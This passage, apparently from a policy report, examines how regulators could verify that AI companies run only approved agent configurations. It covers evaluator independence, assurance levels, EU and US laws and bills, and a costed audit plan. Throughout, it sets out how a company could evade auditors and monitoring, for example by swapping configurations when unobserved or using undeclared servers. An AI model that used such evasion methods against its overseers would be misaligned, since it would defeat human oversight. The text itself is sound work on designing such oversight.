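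The Gujarat reform also took the choice of auditor away from the plant, and no company has given up that choice. Anthropic chose METR, and OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on site. OpenAI says it screens for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which any host would want to do. But the evaluators still depend on the companies for access, and an organization that exists to study the most advanced models has little to study without it.

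Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because Anthropic can withdraw everything it has granted. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. Yet METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's reasoning and disclosed how heavily Anthropic redacted its work, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. Nobody knows how either side would behave if a finding could stop a product worth billions.

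Other arrangements look weaker by the open letter's standard. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Accenture announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with AI companies. China's air monitoring firms had central funding, but cities still won them over with other contracts.

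In a version of the Gujarat system for AI, every company above a certain size could pay a levy into a pool, and a regulator would assign evaluators from a list of qualified organizations. A second team would repeat a random share of the first team's checks. Several bills in the US Congress would go further and involve government evaluators directly.

Random assignment works less well when few organizations are qualified, and each new team would need months to learn a company's systems. Repeat checks are also harder than in Gujarat. A chimney's emissions will probably be similar a week later, but an agent's configuration may change before a second team can check it. The first team would have to save what it saw (the attestation, the time and the agent's recent work) in a form that neither it nor the company could alter.

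## What do laws and current proposals require, and what would stronger checks cost?

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted outside evaluators voluntarily and can ask them to leave. A law could make that access compulsory, but most AI laws so far instead require companies to publish documents and report incidents. The laws that provide for outside checks mainly cover companies that build models, so a company that runs 10,000 agents but builds no models may face few such checks. A law that required an audit would also have to specify how thorough it should be.

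### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for grading audits of frontier AI companies. At each higher level, the auditor gets more time and access, and relies less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
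|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, plus a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the inside of key systems, sample logs, computing records, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | The inside of every model, and any system or decision the auditor asks about | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
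| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, and buildings and staff at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack code, and interviews a few key staff. These checks can reveal glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but the auditor would probably miss anything the company deliberately hid.

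At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and ask staff how decisions are made in practice. This is also the first level at which auditors test *identity*, using statistical signatures to confirm that the company deployed the model they audited. They can find negligence and cherry-picked results, but they assume that the sampled areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

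AAL-3 adds automated monitoring of models, deployments and computing use, and auditors review major decisions as the company makes them. Audits at this level would catch most concealment, but they assume that the monitoring works as intended, so a company that had compromised the monitoring could pass.

Only AAL-4 is designed to detect active deception. It includes hardware attestation, regular unannounced inspections, and several audit teams that don't depend on one another. Auditors would take apart sample chips to look for tampering, attack their own verification tools to find weaknesses, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal undeclared computing.

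A company that runs its approved configuration only for inspectors is actively deceiving them. By this scale, its regulator needs AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible when they wrote. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That advice is reasonable where the most likely problem is haste or sloppiness, but it would do little about a company determined to cheat.

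The dates for the top two levels depended on large investments starting soon. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* described plans for audit pilots at AVERI, a new nonprofit that promotes such audits. The pilots are meant to get the field from "0 to 1". METR's ongoing access at Anthropic resembles AAL-3 in some ways, but AAL-3 also calls for several auditors, authority to examine anything, and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports. Some components of AAL-4 exist, such as enclaves that sign the score of a safety test, but mostly as prototypes.

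The regulator of the company with 10,000 agents may not need all of AAL-4. That level is meant to confirm a developer's whole risk profile, including any secret training runs, to a standard that rival governments might accept in a treaty. The regulator wants to confirm only one claim, about which configurations are running, and can use the AAL-4 tools that help check it.

### Matching checks to the speed of change

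Brundage and colleagues propose setting the frequency of each check by how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as governance, safety culture and incident response, once or twice a year. Each new release, training run or serious incident would trigger its own review. For the fastest-changing matters, including a model's behavior and configuration, automated systems would log every change and raise an alert if something no longer matched what the auditors had certified.

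The rule is a good way to divide an auditor's time if the company is honest, but a dishonest company might leave its official configuration untouched all year and swap in another every night. The auditor should therefore consider how quickly the company could change something and change it back, rather than how quickly it usually changes. By that test, live configurations need constant checking even if they appear stable, while an annual look at who may approve a change is still enough.

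Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse after a material change, but they acknowledge there is no agreement yet on which changes should count as material. If a company edits its agents' prompts every day, the regulator would have to decide in advance which edits are harmless.

### What European law allows inspectors to do

The European Union's AI Act covers organizations that use AI as well as those that build it. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants, judging loan applicants, and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyze data on its performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. This comes close to continuous assurance, except that the provider is checking itself. The organization that uses the system, called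 the deployer, must also monitor it and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider can do the assessment itself. Outside assessors are mainly involved with some biometric systems and with products, such as medical devices, that may need outside certification anyway. Fortune (2026) describes a stricter rule, in which high-risk systems need an external assessment before they go on the market.

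Article 74 of the AI Act makes national product-safety authorities responsible for checking AI systems. Under an older law, Regulation 2019/1020, these authorities can inspect a company's premises without warning, and they can acquire product samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act lets them exercise both powers remotely. If they can't tell from a high-risk system's documents and tests whether it complies, they can also demand its source code.

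For inspecting an AI workforce, posing as ordinary customers may be more useful than making surprise visits, because the company gets no warning that it is being inspected. Uber recognized Portland's inspectors, so to avoid detection an authority would need accounts and payment cards that the company could not trace to the authority.

These powers are useful only where the Act imposes duties. Paying invoices is not on its list of high-risk uses, so the duties that apply to an agent screening job applicants would probably not apply to the 300 agents that move money. The 2024 text set August 2, 2026, as the date for the listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that to as late as December 2, 2027, so any company with a system on the list needs to confirm which date applies.

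The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlies most agents. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. According to Fortune, the code calls for developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing. The code covers the developer's model, so these evaluators would learn nothing about the prompts, tools and permissions that a customer later added.

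The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the clearest requirement for regular audits. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months. A platform can't use the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. These rules would have prevented some of Arthur Andersen's conflicts at Enron. But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the old system.

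### American states and a voluntary accord

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took a very large amount of computing to train. These developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also disclose how much they relied on outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any.

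SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether they are following their safety frameworks. A developer that secretly dropped a promised safeguard could therefore face a penalty, but the ban does not help the state discover that the safeguard is gone.

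New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027. It resembles the California law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law covers a bank or contractor that runs agents on somebody else's model.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point White House commitment that included independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes this as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors. The accord is nonbinding, as Semafor noted (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

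The deadlines for control standards and board reviews come in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so the AI companies are due to hire auditors before they have the standards those auditors might apply. The companies also choose the auditors themselves.

### Bills in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

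They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November and a discussion draft in early December. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including models meant only for internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the sponsors describe the proposal as a minimum that states could add to.

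The government would pick these evaluators, which would remove the main weakness of the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026. But most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Resident evaluators can also get too close to the organizations they work in, even when the government employs them, as bank examiners did.

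The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and would rely on independent verification organizations instead of government testers. The approval would reflect the model as it was on the day of the decision. If the developer changed the system prompt a month later, the regulator would need another way to find out.

The third bill, the FRONTIER Act, also relies on independent organizations but sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original July 2026 version would have tied duties such as independent audits to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

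Other proposals would require regular audits. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft, under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine AI companies periodically. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report any imminent danger of the kinds the draft lists. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that companies could pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. That condition alone would not stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being hired again.

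Continuous monitoring appears less often in laws and proposals. A Senate bill from September 2025, reproduced on congress.wiki, would ask for a plan that includes proposals for automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes stationing independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government does at nuclear plants and large banks. It notes that the Pentagon already keeps staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being built.

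The laws and bills compare as follows:

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Does it check a date, a period or the present? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Law; date of application disputed since the proposed delay | The present, but mainly through self-monitoring; authorities can also inspect on any date | Providers and deployers |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | A period, through yearly audits | Very large platforms and search engines |
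| California SB 53 | In force | Mostly the date of a model's release, plus regular risk summaries | Frontier developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Mostly documents and incidents | Large frontier developers |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Depends on the auditors' terms | Nobody legally; six companies signed |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The date of deployment, and possibly the present, since evaluators would be on site | Frontier developers |
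| MONITOR Act | Bill | The date of release | Frontier developers |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Depends on what the outside organizations examine | Frontier developers |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Two audits a year | Mainly frontier developers |

The last column shows a problem for the regulator of a company that only runs agents. *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (PYMNTS, 2026) noted that a federal draft circulating in June left most AI deployers outside its direct scope. Focusing on developers makes some sense, since a few of them make the models that everyone else uses, and a flaw in one model can affect thousands of customers. But a developer can't stop a customer from removing the refusals from an open-weight model. For uses outside Europe's high-risk list, the regulator would have to get its powers from another source, such as a banking license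 or a government contract.

### A plan for 10,000 agents

Suppose a regulator has such powers over the company with 10,000 agents. The company hosts them all on its own machines, spends $10,000 a year on computing for each, and can swap configurations in ten seconds. The regulator picks the auditors and pays them from a levy on the industry. It wants a 95 percent chance each year of catching the company if it runs a forbidden configuration 5 percent of the time.

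**The annual audit** can be announced in advance. Over several months, the auditors test the safeguards in the approved configurations, read the year's change records, interview the engineers who control the routing, and compare server bills with the list of agents. The nearest available cost estimate is Brundage and colleagues' figure of $1 million for AAL-2. That figure is for developers of frontier models, so an audit of a company that only runs agents might cost less.

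**The secret-date checks** use records that the company files with an outside party every hour. Throughout the year, the regulator randomly picks hours whose records have already been filed, and auditors compare those records with payments, suppliers' emails and messages that customers saved. They also recompute a tenth of the agents' outputs from those hours. If auditors recognized every false record, 59 hours would be enough. If they miss one false record in five, they need 74, so the plan uses 75. The plan also includes six unannounced site visits to look for undeclared machines.

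**Attestation** covers the 300 agents that move money. Each large payment carries a signed statement of the configuration that produced it, and the company's bank refuses any that lacks one.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | AAL-2 estimate | $1,000,000 |
| Checks of filed records | 75 checks, two auditor-days each, at $2,000 a day | $300,000 |
| Recomputing outputs | A tenth of the outputs from 75 hours, at a third of the original computing cost | $29,000 |
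| Unannounced visits | Six visits by three auditors for three days each, plus $4,000 for travel per visit | $132,000 |
| Building and maintaining attestation | $800,000 spread over four years, plus $200,000 a year for upkeep | $400,000 |
| Extra computing for attestation | 300 agents, with a 3 percent loss of throughput | $93,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,954,000** |

The total is about $195 per agent, or 2 percent of the company's $100 million computing bill. The inputs are illustrative guesses, except for the audit estimate and the measured effects on computing. Someone planning a real program should replace the guesses with price quotes.

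The cost of attestation is the hardest to predict, because the 3 percent loss assumes well-tuned software. At a 40 percent loss, the worst Asad and Grunseid measured with standard software, the extra computing for the 300 agents would cost $2 million instead of $93,000, and the whole plan would cost about $3.9 million. Attesting all 10,000 agents would take about $3.1 million of extra computing a year at a 3 percent loss and $67 million at 40 percent, so it makes sense to start with the agents that can do the most damage.

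Most of the other costs barely depend on the number of agents, so a company with 100 agents might still pay more for the checks than the $1 million it spends on computing. A regulator could instead audit small companies every few years, or require the full plan only where agents handle large payments or safety records.

The plan would also need changes if the company rented its agents. The big providers didn't offer attested answers as of May 2026, so the provider would have to send its own records directly to the auditor, showing which model it served. This would probably be cheaper than attestation, but the regulator would have to trust the provider.

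The evidence for *identity* is strongest for the large payments, because the machine that attests must also produce the payment. For the other agents, the evidence for identity and *duration* depends on the filed records and on how well the auditors can spot a false one. If the company cheated only 1 percent of the time, 75 checks a year would catch it in about 45 percent of years. The evidence for *effectiveness* comes from the annual audit, and even months of testing can miss a way around a safeguard.

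*Coverage* remains the weakest part. The hourly records omit agents on servers the company never declared. The bank's rule closes this gap for large payments, and the visits and server bills might expose undeclared machines in the company's own name. A contractor who ran forbidden agents on the company's behalf could escape all these checks. To detect this, the regulator could copy AAL-4 and offer a reward to anyone at the company or the contractor who reveals undeclared computing.
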